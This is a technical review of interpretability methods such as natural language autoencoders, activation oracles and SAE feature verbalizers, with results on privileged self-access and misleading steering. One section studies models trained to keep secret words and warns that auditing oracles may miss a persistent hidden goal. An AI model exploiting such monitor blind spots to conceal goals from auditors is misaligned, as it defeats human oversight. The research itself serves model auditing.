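Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is zero, so the expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the options, but the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is also zero. The expected error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

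Lek and colleagues address this by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewarding explanations that help remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out vertical options that the noisy copy left open. On Gemma 3 12B, 60.8 per cent of the resulting claims were unsupported, compared with 77.8 per cent for an ordinary NLA they trained. The other two models also improved, and the explanations remained about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported in all three models, which is unsurprising because the new reward doesn't depend on whether claims are true either.

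Bazzani and Mossing check explanations for accuracy by having Claude Opus 4.8 reward accurate claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Using the extra reward only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere. They also found that longer training can make explanations less useful. Mentions of plausible methods for solving a maths problem became more common early in training, then declined while reconstruction continued to improve.

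### When the object is a single feature

These decoders can also be used to explain a single feature, by inserting its decoder direction as if it were an activation. So far this has worked no better than methods designed for features, as *SAEExplainer*'s comparison showed for Activation Oracles. Karvonen and colleagues added about 45,000 well-explained SAE features to the oracle's training. The oracle became much better at describing features but didn't beat GPT-5 mini, which had written the training explanations from activating examples. The extra data helped little on the auditing tasks, so the researchers left it out of the final training mixture.

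A researcher can ask an oracle follow-up questions. For a feature that appears to represent sports stadiums, they can ask separately whether it relates to sports, stadiums or libraries. The answers could help narrow a broad label, but the researcher would need to check them against the feature's real activations.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, inserted SAE features into the released verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B and got passable explanations for some of them. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and give no success rate. The reconstruction test did not work for single features. When they gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, it almost always produced a vector very different from the feature's direction. This is probably because the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations, which also contain the last word, the style and the wider context.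 Even a perfect label for one feature doesn't describe those, so a low reconstruction score is not evidence against the label.

A more natural use of an NLA is to steer the model with a feature and decode the resulting activations. Bazzani and Mossing did this with vectors for 58 concepts, adding each one at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model read unrelated text. The concept appeared more reliably in the verbalizer's output when its input came from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better than the single-layer one. These were steering vectors for known concepts rather than SAE features, and they had the same norm as a typical activation, so weaker or less familiar features may be harder to detect.

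Rewarding the verbalizer for accurate claims made it less sensitive to these artificially added concepts. This may be because the reward penalises claims that the text contradicts, and the added concepts have no basis in the text.

The reconstructor can also turn a description into a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They reconstructed both versions and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit the rewritten explanation. The subtraction removes most of what the two descriptions share, so it might be fairer to compare a feature's direction with such a difference than with the whole reconstruction, which Lin and Chanin used.

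## Whose knowledge the explanation contains

A researcher takes an activation from the sentence "My name is Alice", inserts it into a verbalizer and asks which country Alice comes from. The verbalizer answers "England". Perhaps the model under study had learned where Alice comes from, and the activation contained that fact. Or perhaps the activation contained little more than the words of the sentence, and the verbalizer recovered the name and guessed from it. The verbalizer may also have given a common answer that had little to do with the activation. The researcher learns something new about the model only if the answer draws on the model's own knowledge, and the wording of the answer doesn't show whether it does.

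### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the activations matter by leaving them out. They used six sets of questions from earlier work, about things such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. Each question comes with a short passage that mentions its subject.

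They compared three ways of answering. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the passage. A verbalizer trained on the LatentQA data receives the activations of every token. The text-only baseline is an ordinary copy of the model that reads the passage and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the average scores for two models with 8 billion parameters:

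| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Despite the tie on Llama, the trained verbalizer was better at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming the country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The 20-token limit handicapped the text-only model, which tends to write longer answers. Patchscopes' results were unstable. Its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran its jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

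The tie shows that these questions can't distinguish a method that reads a model's knowledge from one that reads the passage. This weakens some of the early evidence for Patchscopes, which came from questions of this kind. Beating a probe on them is also less impressive than it sounds, because a probe has to learn which currency goes with which country from its training examples, while a verbalizer already contains that information. The results don't prove that the verbalizer made no use of the activations, since it and the model under study began as copies of the same model and either could have supplied the answer.

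### Rebuilding the input text

A verbalizer can answer from the passage only if the activations preserve it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Given only the last token's activation, the best version scored 13. It often kept the structure of the text but got the names wrong, turning "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

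They then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked the same questions. With texts rebuilt from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer. With texts rebuilt from a single activation, it averaged about 0.31, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with 32 attempts at each answer and about 0.10 with one.

A text with the wrong names often still leads to the right answer. One likely reason is that many of the questions have few plausible answers. For example, a sentence about a stadium rules out most sports.

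So text recovery could explain the scores, although the experiment doesn't establish that verbalizers work this way. Bauer and colleagues give this possibility as a reason Activation Oracles are hard to evaluate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text recovery an explicit step. One model rebuilds the text from the activation, and another answers questions from the rebuilt text. Readers can inspect the rebuilt text, but the score compares the answers with the source text, so anything the model under study added can't raise it.

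### People that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people with six attributes each: country, food, drink, music, sport and board game. PersonaQA has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version has invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

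For each version, they fine-tuned a model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They took its activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about that person's attributes. The verbalizer's training data contained nothing about these people. The table gives Llama's scores, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
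|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of Patchscopes' 0.12 score on the shuffled version comes from sports and board games, which have a small number of common answers. A text-only model that also had 32 attempts scored 0.19 on both, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The fine-tuned model had learned many of the facts. When the researchers prompted it directly about the fantasy people, it gave the right country 86 per cent of the time and the right board game 50 per cent.

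For countries, 94 per cent of the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled model matched the original, plausible attribute, and only 3 per cent matched what the model had learned. The model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the verbalizer would nearly always have answered Pakistan. It apparently recovered the name from the activations and relied on its own associations to supply the country.

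In the reverse test, which is just as damaging, the verbalizer had been trained on information about the fantasy people, while the model under study was an ordinary Llama that had not. A verbalizer that reported only what the activations contained should score zero, but the trained verbalizer averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. In a related test, where the model under study had been trained on this information, the same methods averaged 0.24 and 0.35.

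The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, because the related test used people who were missing from the verbalizer's own training data. Both also used a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing a familiar answer would succeed at least about one time in ten. Even so, the verbalizers were about as accurate on facts the model under study couldn't have learned as on facts it had learned.

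### How much the zeros prove

The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence than the 94 per cent because, as in the Activation Oracles' test on biographies, the model may not have retrieved the facts when it read the name. Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes on the larger fantasy set. The probes averaged only 0.25, about the same as the trained verbalizer. But they were trained on just 160 people, so the low score doesn't show whether the facts were there.

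The fantasy version also requires words that the verbalizer has never seen. An activation could contain a direction that the fine-tuned model's later layers turn into "Zephyrball", but a verbalizer without the fine-tuned weights could not produce the word. Unfamiliar words can't explain why the trained verbalizer scored close to zero on the shuffled version, where all the answers are ordinary words.

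In one follow-up test, a verbalizer did sometimes read the model's own conclusions. The input listed a person's attributes without giving the name, and ended with "Their name is". A verbalizer that hadn't learned the shuffled facts never produced the full name, but it produced part of it up to 14 per cent of the time when the activations came from the last layers of a model that had learned them. It never did so with activations from a model that hadn't. The model was about to write the name at that point, and Li and colleagues note that multiplying the activation by the unembedding matrix would be a simpler way to see this.

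Stronger evidence comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applied a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer to fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on. Each copy had its own secret word. Where three copies had read exactly the same text, the verbalizer named the right copy's word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions. Text recovery alone can't explain this, because it would give the same answer for all three copies.

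These results are compatible with PersonaQA if verbalizers can read some but not all of what a model adds to its input. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret word may leave that word active almost everywhere, whereas the model has to look up a person's favourite drink. The Activation Oracles' score of about 14 per cent on shuffled biographies suggests that a more widely trained verbalizer can read some of these facts. All the experiments by Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters, and most used questions with short factual answers.

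### Whether a model explains itself best

A verbalizer might read activations correctly and still have no advantage over a different model trained for the same job. The privileged access hypothesis predicts that it does have one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests this by training several models to explain the same model, using the same labels. It covers three tasks:

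- **Feature description.** The explaining model receives an SAE feature's direction and describes which inputs activate the feature.
- **Activation patching.** While the model under study reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** The model under study answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: B". The explaining model predicts the answer without the hint.

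The next table covers feature descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B. The first score column gives a judge model's rating of how similar the descriptions are to existing labels. The other columns give simulation scores, multiplied by 100. Training used only SAE features, so the scores for whole activations and for differences between two activations test whether the ability to describe features extends to other kinds of input.

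| Explaining model | Similarity to label | SAE features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
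| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B clearly outperforms Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, and learns from much less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, about 1,000 per layer, Llama reached a similarity score of about 54, which is 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen reached about 25, or 35 per cent of its final score. A model that needs only 1,000 labels per layer could describe the remaining features itself.

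### Self-knowledge or a shared space

Other rows in the same table suggest a less striking explanation than self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, explains Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself does. On features from Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 57.1 for similarity to the labels, Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. A closely related model can therefore explain a model's features better than the model itself can.

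Performance tended to be better when the two models' activations were more similar. On the texts that activate each feature most, the correlation with Llama-3.1-8B's activation patterns was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B and close to zero for Qwen.

The 70-billion-parameter model is the best test of this explanation. Its activations have twice as many dimensions as the smaller model's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the smaller model's vectors into its own space. The researchers compared a projection that started from random numbers with one they had first trained to convert the smaller model's activations on ordinary text into the larger model's activations on the same text. This alignment raised the similarity score from 63.9 to 74.1, only two points below the score for the smaller model's explanations of itself. The two models' explanations were equally good at predicting the activations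 of SAE features.

For SAE features, then, most of the apparent privilege seems to come from not needing a translation. Qwen also began with a random projection, so its slow start may partly reflect the time it took to learn the projection.

On whole activations, the aligned 70-billion-parameter model remained far behind, at 33.8 against 49.7. This could mean that a model has an advantage with its own activations that a linear projection can't supply. But both Qwen and the larger model did worse here than copying the label of the nearest training feature. This suggests that what they learned from features didn't transfer to whole activations, perhaps because training on features alone had fitted the projection to features. Training on whole activations as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

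### What the other two tasks measure

Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama-3.1-8B did. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions about Qwen.

| Explaining model | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

When Llama-3.1-8B was the model under study, Llama predicted better by about 7 points on each task. A general difference in ability between the two models can't explain both results.

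However, little of this advantage depends on reading activations. When Qwen was trained for the patching task without the inserted activation, it still got 59.9 per cent right, more than Llama did with the activation. The input-ablation task, which has the largest gap, doesn't involve an inserted vector. Qwen may succeed by working out how it would answer the question and reporting that answer.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this self-simulation and distinguishes it from a model examining its own states. In its experiments, a linear probe given only the input embeddings did as well as the models' self-reports.

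The advantage may also be fragile. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a wider range of prediction tasks and found that, with equal training data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. One possible explanation is that on a wide range of tasks, both predictors must first learn how the model generally behaves, so an advantage from self-access might appear only with more data.

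*Masked by Consensus* (2026) offers another reason for the mixed results. It trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations were more informative in all nine comparisons, but on mathematics questions they gave no advantage even when the models disagreed. If the models' knowledge mostly overlaps, an average over all questions will hide any knowledge that only one of them has. PersonaQA avoids this problem by giving one model facts that the other lacks.

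### Explaining another model's features

Meng and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer can explain the SAE features of a different model. They applied the SAEVerbalizer they had trained on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to features from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions.

An adapter converts the smaller model's activations x into the larger model's space:

A(x) = Wx + b

They trained it by running both models on the same ordinary text and matching the activations token by token, so it needed no feature labels. A feature's direction v is something the model adds to an activation, so the right conversion is the change that it causes in the adapter's output:

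A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

The constant b cancels out, and the verbalizer receives Wv.

The table compares this with verbalizers trained on the smaller models themselves, each with 24,000 labelled features. It gives the percentage of explanations that agreed with the existing label, on three sets of test features.

| Source of the features | Verbalizer | Standard selection | Low index numbers | Strict selection |
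|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Its own | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |

The larger verbalizer slightly improves explanations for the smallest model and worsens them for the middle one, which has 4 billion parameters. The gain on the standard selection is 0.6 points, or six features out of 1,000, from a single training run. The middle model's losses of 5 to 7 points are more convincing.

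This fits a trade-off between skill at explaining vectors and accuracy in translating them. The 27-billion-parameter verbalizer is a better explainer but receives an imperfect translation of the vectors. The 1-billion-parameter model explains its own features so poorly that using the larger verbalizer still improves the explanations, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model explains its own well enough that switching makes them worse. Privileged access in this sense is a modest advantage that a more capable explainer can outweigh.

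Transfer between unrelated models has worked much less well. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six sets of questions was between 0 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for Llama reading its own. Ministral's wrong answers were fluent, such as giving Japan as the origin of paella when it read activations from a sentence about the dish. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might help, and they didn't first align the activations on ordinary text as Meng and colleagues did. The Gemma models also share a tokenizer, which makes alignment easier.

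### What follows for a single feature

The text-recovery objection is much weaker for single features. A feature's decoder direction is a fixed part of the SAE's weights and doesn't come from any particular sentence, so the verbalizer has no input text to recover and repeat. It might recover the kind of text on which the feature is usually active, but that would be a large part of a correct explanation.

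Some evidence suggests that trained verbalizers get their explanations from the direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes a feature that is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its existing label was about computational and algorithmic processes. The trained model, which hadn't seen this feature in training, correctly described it as active on phrases that express comparison or contrast. In a hand check of 100 explanations that the judge had given the lowest score, only about 28 were clear mistakes by the trained model, while about 44 were due to faulty labels.

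The verbalizer's own knowledge remains a problem. If a company fine-tunes a model on internal documents in which "Bluebird" is a payroll system, an SAE trained on the new model might have a feature for that system. A verbalizer based on the original model could recover the word from the feature's direction and explain the feature as a North American songbird, much as Li and colleagues' verbalizer put Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan.

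Generation scoring might not catch this mistake. A text about songbirds will probably contain the word "bluebird", which could activate the feature. A better test would use texts about songbirds that avoid the word and texts about payroll that never name the system. But to think of including the payroll texts, someone would have to suspect the meaning that the verbalizer missed.

Verbalizers also tend to mention certain words even when they are wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested fine-tuned models, each with a particular word for the verbalizer to identify, and counted how often the explanations for one model mentioned another model's word. Such false positives were rare, except for "book" and "song". For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the sets of explanations for models with a different word. This tendency helps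 to explain why those two words also had unusually high success rates.

The same control works for SAE features. If a verbalizer gives a similar explanation for many unrelated directions, that explanation contains little information about any one of them. Ferrando and colleagues used random vectors and other features' directions as controls in the same way for steering.

The question can also introduce assumptions. Li and colleagues inserted activations from a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and stated in the prompt that the currency must be the shekel. The trained verbalizer's output agreed. When the prompt suggested the forint but expressed doubt, the output corrected the suggestion and named the New Zealand dollar. A fixed prompt that doesn't suggest an answer, like SAEVerbalizer's, avoids this problem, although follow-up questions to an oracle about a feature could easily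 reintroduce it.

Single features have an advantage over whole activations because researchers can test an explanation on new inputs. If a description correctly predicts when a feature is active in the model under study, it describes what triggers the feature well, even if the verbalizer produced it from general knowledge. The source of the explanation matters more when nobody runs that test, or when the model has learned something that neither the verbalizer nor the researcher would think of.

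### Concepts an oracle fails to name

A verbalizer can also leave out something the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied models that had each learned to keep a word secret. They trained an Activation Oracle on each model's activations, expecting it to specialize in reading that model, but it often became worse at naming the secret word.

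The effect was clearest for models that gave hints about their secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model, before it had any secret, identified the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The hints may have made the word easy to guess, but that can't explain the difference between the oracles, because they all received the same activations.

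Probes on the oracle's internal activations could still identify the secret word well above chance, but the oracle gave the word a low probability when it answered. When the researchers removed part of what the oracle had learned in training, the probability rose again. The failure therefore seems to lie in how the oracle turns its internal representations into an answer.

A possible reason is that the oracle learned to disregard the secret word, which was present throughout its training and never helped it answer a question. Similarly, the natural language autoencoder learned to drop a sentence about Carthage because the sentence was the same for every activation. If this is right, a verbalizer could be least reliable about whatever is constantly present in the model it was trained on, such as a persistent goal.

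Training a verbalizer on labels could have a related effect for SAE features, if the verbalizer represents an aspect of a direction internally but omits it because the labels never mention it. Nobody has yet tested this for single features. The oracle result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five secret words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret word. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to try an oracle trained on the original model before training a new one on the model they suspect.

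## When steered output misleads

An explanation can be wrong because the explainer relies on its own knowledge, or because of the feature's role in the model, the wording of the prompt or the strength of the intervention. These errors are hard to spot by reading, because the model usually answers fluently whether the explanation is right or wrong.

### One feature, three wrong answers

The event-listener feature described earlier is number 41101 in Goodfire's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. It is active on code that defines event handlers, the functions a program runs when something happens, such as a mouse click. The table compares the definitions Pepper and colleagues got from the untrained model at three steering strengths with those from a trained adapter. "Hits" is the share of texts written from an explanation that activate the feature.

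| Strength | Untrained model | Hits | Trained adapter | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% | Event listener and callback function definitions | 100% |
| 2 | A device that detects and reports an event, or an alarm | 17% | Code that defines a new event handler or callback | 98% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or gathering | 3% | Code that defines the event-handling function | 100% |

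They call this example "cherry-picked but not unique", and the untrained method often failed completely across the whole test set. For about 31 per cent of features in this SAE, none of the untrained explanations from six steering strengths led to a single text that activated the feature. The figure was 12 per cent for their simplest adapter and 13 per cent for the existing labels, so some of these features are hard to activate from any description.

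The cause is the insertion strength, which has to suit the feature. The simplest check is to compare answers at neighbouring strengths and distrust all of them if they disagree. Asking again at strength 1 would have given the same answer, because the researchers always took the model's most probable next token.

### Features that detect a concept without producing it

Steering reveals what a feature makes the model write. It reveals much less about a feature that mainly registers something in the input. Arad and colleagues call these input features, and they call features with a recognisable effect on the text output features. The input and output scores that tell them apart both use the twenty tokens that the decoder direction favours most. The input score is the share of top activating tokens on that list. For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," and amplify the feature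 strongly. They then take the listed token that ranks highest among the possible next tokens and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. A token near the top of the ranking has r/|V| close to zero, so the score is roughly the probability that the feature adds.

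The feature for "primary", which produced "school school school" at high strength, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. "Hair" is a fair description of its effect, but it doesn't identify what activates the feature.

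A few features score high on both, and these can be the most misleading. One is active on "contact" and promotes that word most, but when Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses". Amplifying another, for "mission", produced "statement". The model seems to continue as if it had just read the feature's word, so someone reading the steered text would label the feature with the word that usually comes next. The list of promoted tokens would correct the label, since "contact" is at the top and "lenses" is much further down.

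Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Arad and colleagues counted how many of the twenty listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no improvement. Choosing later layers alone doesn't explain the gain, because it raised the average only to about 0.8. But the output score and the success measure use the same token list, so some of the gain follows from how they are defined.

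A benchmark with a separate judge is a better test. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 models towards hundreds of concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B after removing weaker output features.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
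|---|---|---|
| All SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, without steering | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement for the filtered features over Wu and colleagues' original figures. The gain over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run is smaller, at 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the threshold.

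Wu and colleagues found further evidence that detecting a concept and producing it are separate abilities. They replaced each concept's labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in a set of example texts. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

If a feature has a low output score, the steered text may describe something other than that feature. The score takes only one short run to compute, but it can miss real effects because it tracks only tokens that the decoder direction favours directly. A feature that works through later layers, or that changes the tone of a text, could score low and still have an effect worth describing.

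### When the vector acts on the request

Researchers who prompt a model for a definition assume that it will treat the inserted vector as the thing to define. The vector may instead change how the model responds to the request.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* gives a clear example from Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. The researchers obtained a refusal direction by comparing the model's weights with those of a copy edited to stop it refusing. When they asked the model to explain this direction, its answers included "not interested" and "refusing to deal with a situation", which are about right. At large steering strengths, the model refused to answer the question. A combination of two SAE features, both apparently related to refusal, reproduced the direction's effect well, though the direction itself was not a single SAE feature.

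A refusal is useful evidence here if the reader recognises it as an effect of the vector and doesn't discard it as a failed run. Another of the model's answers was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", which could be a definition by example or an actual refusal. Other features could interfere less visibly. A feature for French might make the model give its definition in French, and one for agreement might make it accept whatever the prompt suggests.

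The self-explanations of another Phi-3 feature, number 23629, often contained the word "no", much like those of a refusal feature, but its activating examples came from worked solutions to arithmetic problems. When the researchers steered with it, the model wrote "NO" and then broke down at high strengths. They thought it possible that the model refuses in some texts where the feature is active, but that the feature doesn't cause the refusal.

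One check is to insert the same vector into an unrelated request, such as a question about the capital of France. If the model also refuses to answer that question, the vector is changing its behaviour and not just supplying a word to define.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about whether behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They kept the vectors fixed and changed the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector that represented "expected" should now favour A, but steering mostly followed the old letters. After subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length, the average shift was 3.00 in the direction the letters predicted and −0.33 in the direction the meanings predicted.

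The letters had the larger effect in all five rearrangements. Meaning had the larger effect on another dataset, of judgements about everyday actions, so the problem isn't universal. The vectors were also built from labelled answers, whereas an SAE finds its features without labels. But anyone who tests an explanation by checking whether steering changes a multiple-choice answer should relabel the options and test again.

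### Content from the prompt or the adapter

Part of an explanation may come from the text around the vector. A reader of the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that the placeholder "X" in their method drew some explanations towards letters of the alphabet. For example, one answer for the "Char" feature was that "char" usually means a single letter of the alphabet. The same reader found that replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" in the question also changed the explanations slightly.

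Adding activating sentences to the prompt also brings their subject matter into the model's explanation. For the "Char" feature, the reader's sentences mentioned the Catholic Charismatic Renewal and a prison ministry, and the model explained the feature as a religious order or movement. But the feature is active on words beginning with "Char", whatever the subject.

A trained adapter's learned bias vector also adds content to the output. Pepper and colleagues' adapters produce typical training labels even when the input is a zero vector. Repeated sampling from one adapter gave "numerical values and measurements" and "technical terms related to databases". Adapters trained on Wikipedia topics produced more specific subjects, often Russian writers and film-makers with the Llama adapter, and pop and rock music with one for a Qwen model. Any of these would look like a reasonable explanation to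 a reader who believed the input was a real feature.

Feature 41101 shows how the bias and the feature compete. The table paraphrases the explanations from the adapter trained on capitalised labels.

| Strength | Explanation of feature 41101 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | An assistant introduces a new idea or function and its use |
| 0.8 | An assistant describes ways of processing input |
| 1.3 and 2.1 | Callbacks and event handling in programs |
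| 3.4 | A function that runs in response to something |
| 5.5 | The preposition "on" or "at" |

At a strength of 0.5, almost all of the output comes from the bias, and it could describe thousands of features. At 5.5, the adapter no longer controls the answer, and the model returns to writing dictionary definitions. The "on" may not be entirely random, since event handlers often have names such as "onClick". Training therefore widens the range of strengths that work, but doesn't remove the need to check them.

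This competition may also explain some broad labels. Pepper and colleagues looked at the features in their 70-billion-parameter model where detection and generation scoring disagreed most about the best explanation. With each of two adapters, for 17 of the top 20 features, the explanation with the best generation score came from a higher strength than the one with the best detection score. They suggest that explanations at low strengths are broader because the bias influences them more.

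A researcher can find out what the prompt and adapter contribute by running them with a zero vector and with random vectors. An explanation that also appears in those runs is poor evidence about the feature.

### Activations the model never produces by itself

When a model reads ordinary text, its activations occupy only part of the available space. Steering can push them outside that region, and the model's response may then have little to do with the feature's ordinary role.

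Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen even when the output looks right. Their toy network answers "A" if the activations of its three hidden units sum to more than zero. It receives two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input, each a list of four numbers. The researchers subtract the average B input from the average A input and add the resulting vector, δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B input.

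| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus δ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus δ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ makes the network output "A" for both B inputs, so δ appears to represent A. But for the first kind of B, that output comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that δ works through the network's normal route to "A". The network also wouldn't classify the average of the two A inputs as A, because that average has a sum of 0.

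The toy case shows only that such hidden routes are possible. In real networks, Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, shifted activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't necessarily make conclusions drawn from these interventions wrong, because later layers may ignore the difference. But harm is hard to rule out, because a change with no visible effect in one context can alter the answer in another.

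Other studies show the side effects more directly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a model represents the average of a distribution of numbers, and finds that the activations for averages between 300 and 700 lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve produced predictions unlike any of the distributions in the experiment, while steering along the curve produced predictions much closer to them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also uses paths that follow the natural activations. This solution is hard to apply to self-explanation, which starts from a single direction and has no curve to follow.

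Stronger steering also makes models worse at their task. For every steering method Wu and colleagues tested, a higher strength made the responses less relevant to the instruction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains such losses by assuming that activations become less usable as they move away from their typical region. The decline can be abrupt. In the Phi-3 study, when a sycophancy vector of length 100 was added, the model agreed, in slightly odd English, that people should eat candy for every meal. At length 120, its answers broke down into fragments and line breaks.

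A vector's most visible effect may also come from a small part of it. Steering vectors made from contrasting examples push the model the wrong way on many inputs, a problem studied in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026). In that study, between 1 and 5 per cent of such a vector's squared length lay along "sharp" directions, where tiny changes cause large, erratic swings in behaviour. Steering along these directions alone had the opposite of the intended effect 53 to 100 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether SAE decoder directions have the same flaw, but the result is a reason to steer with a feature on several prompts before describing its effect.

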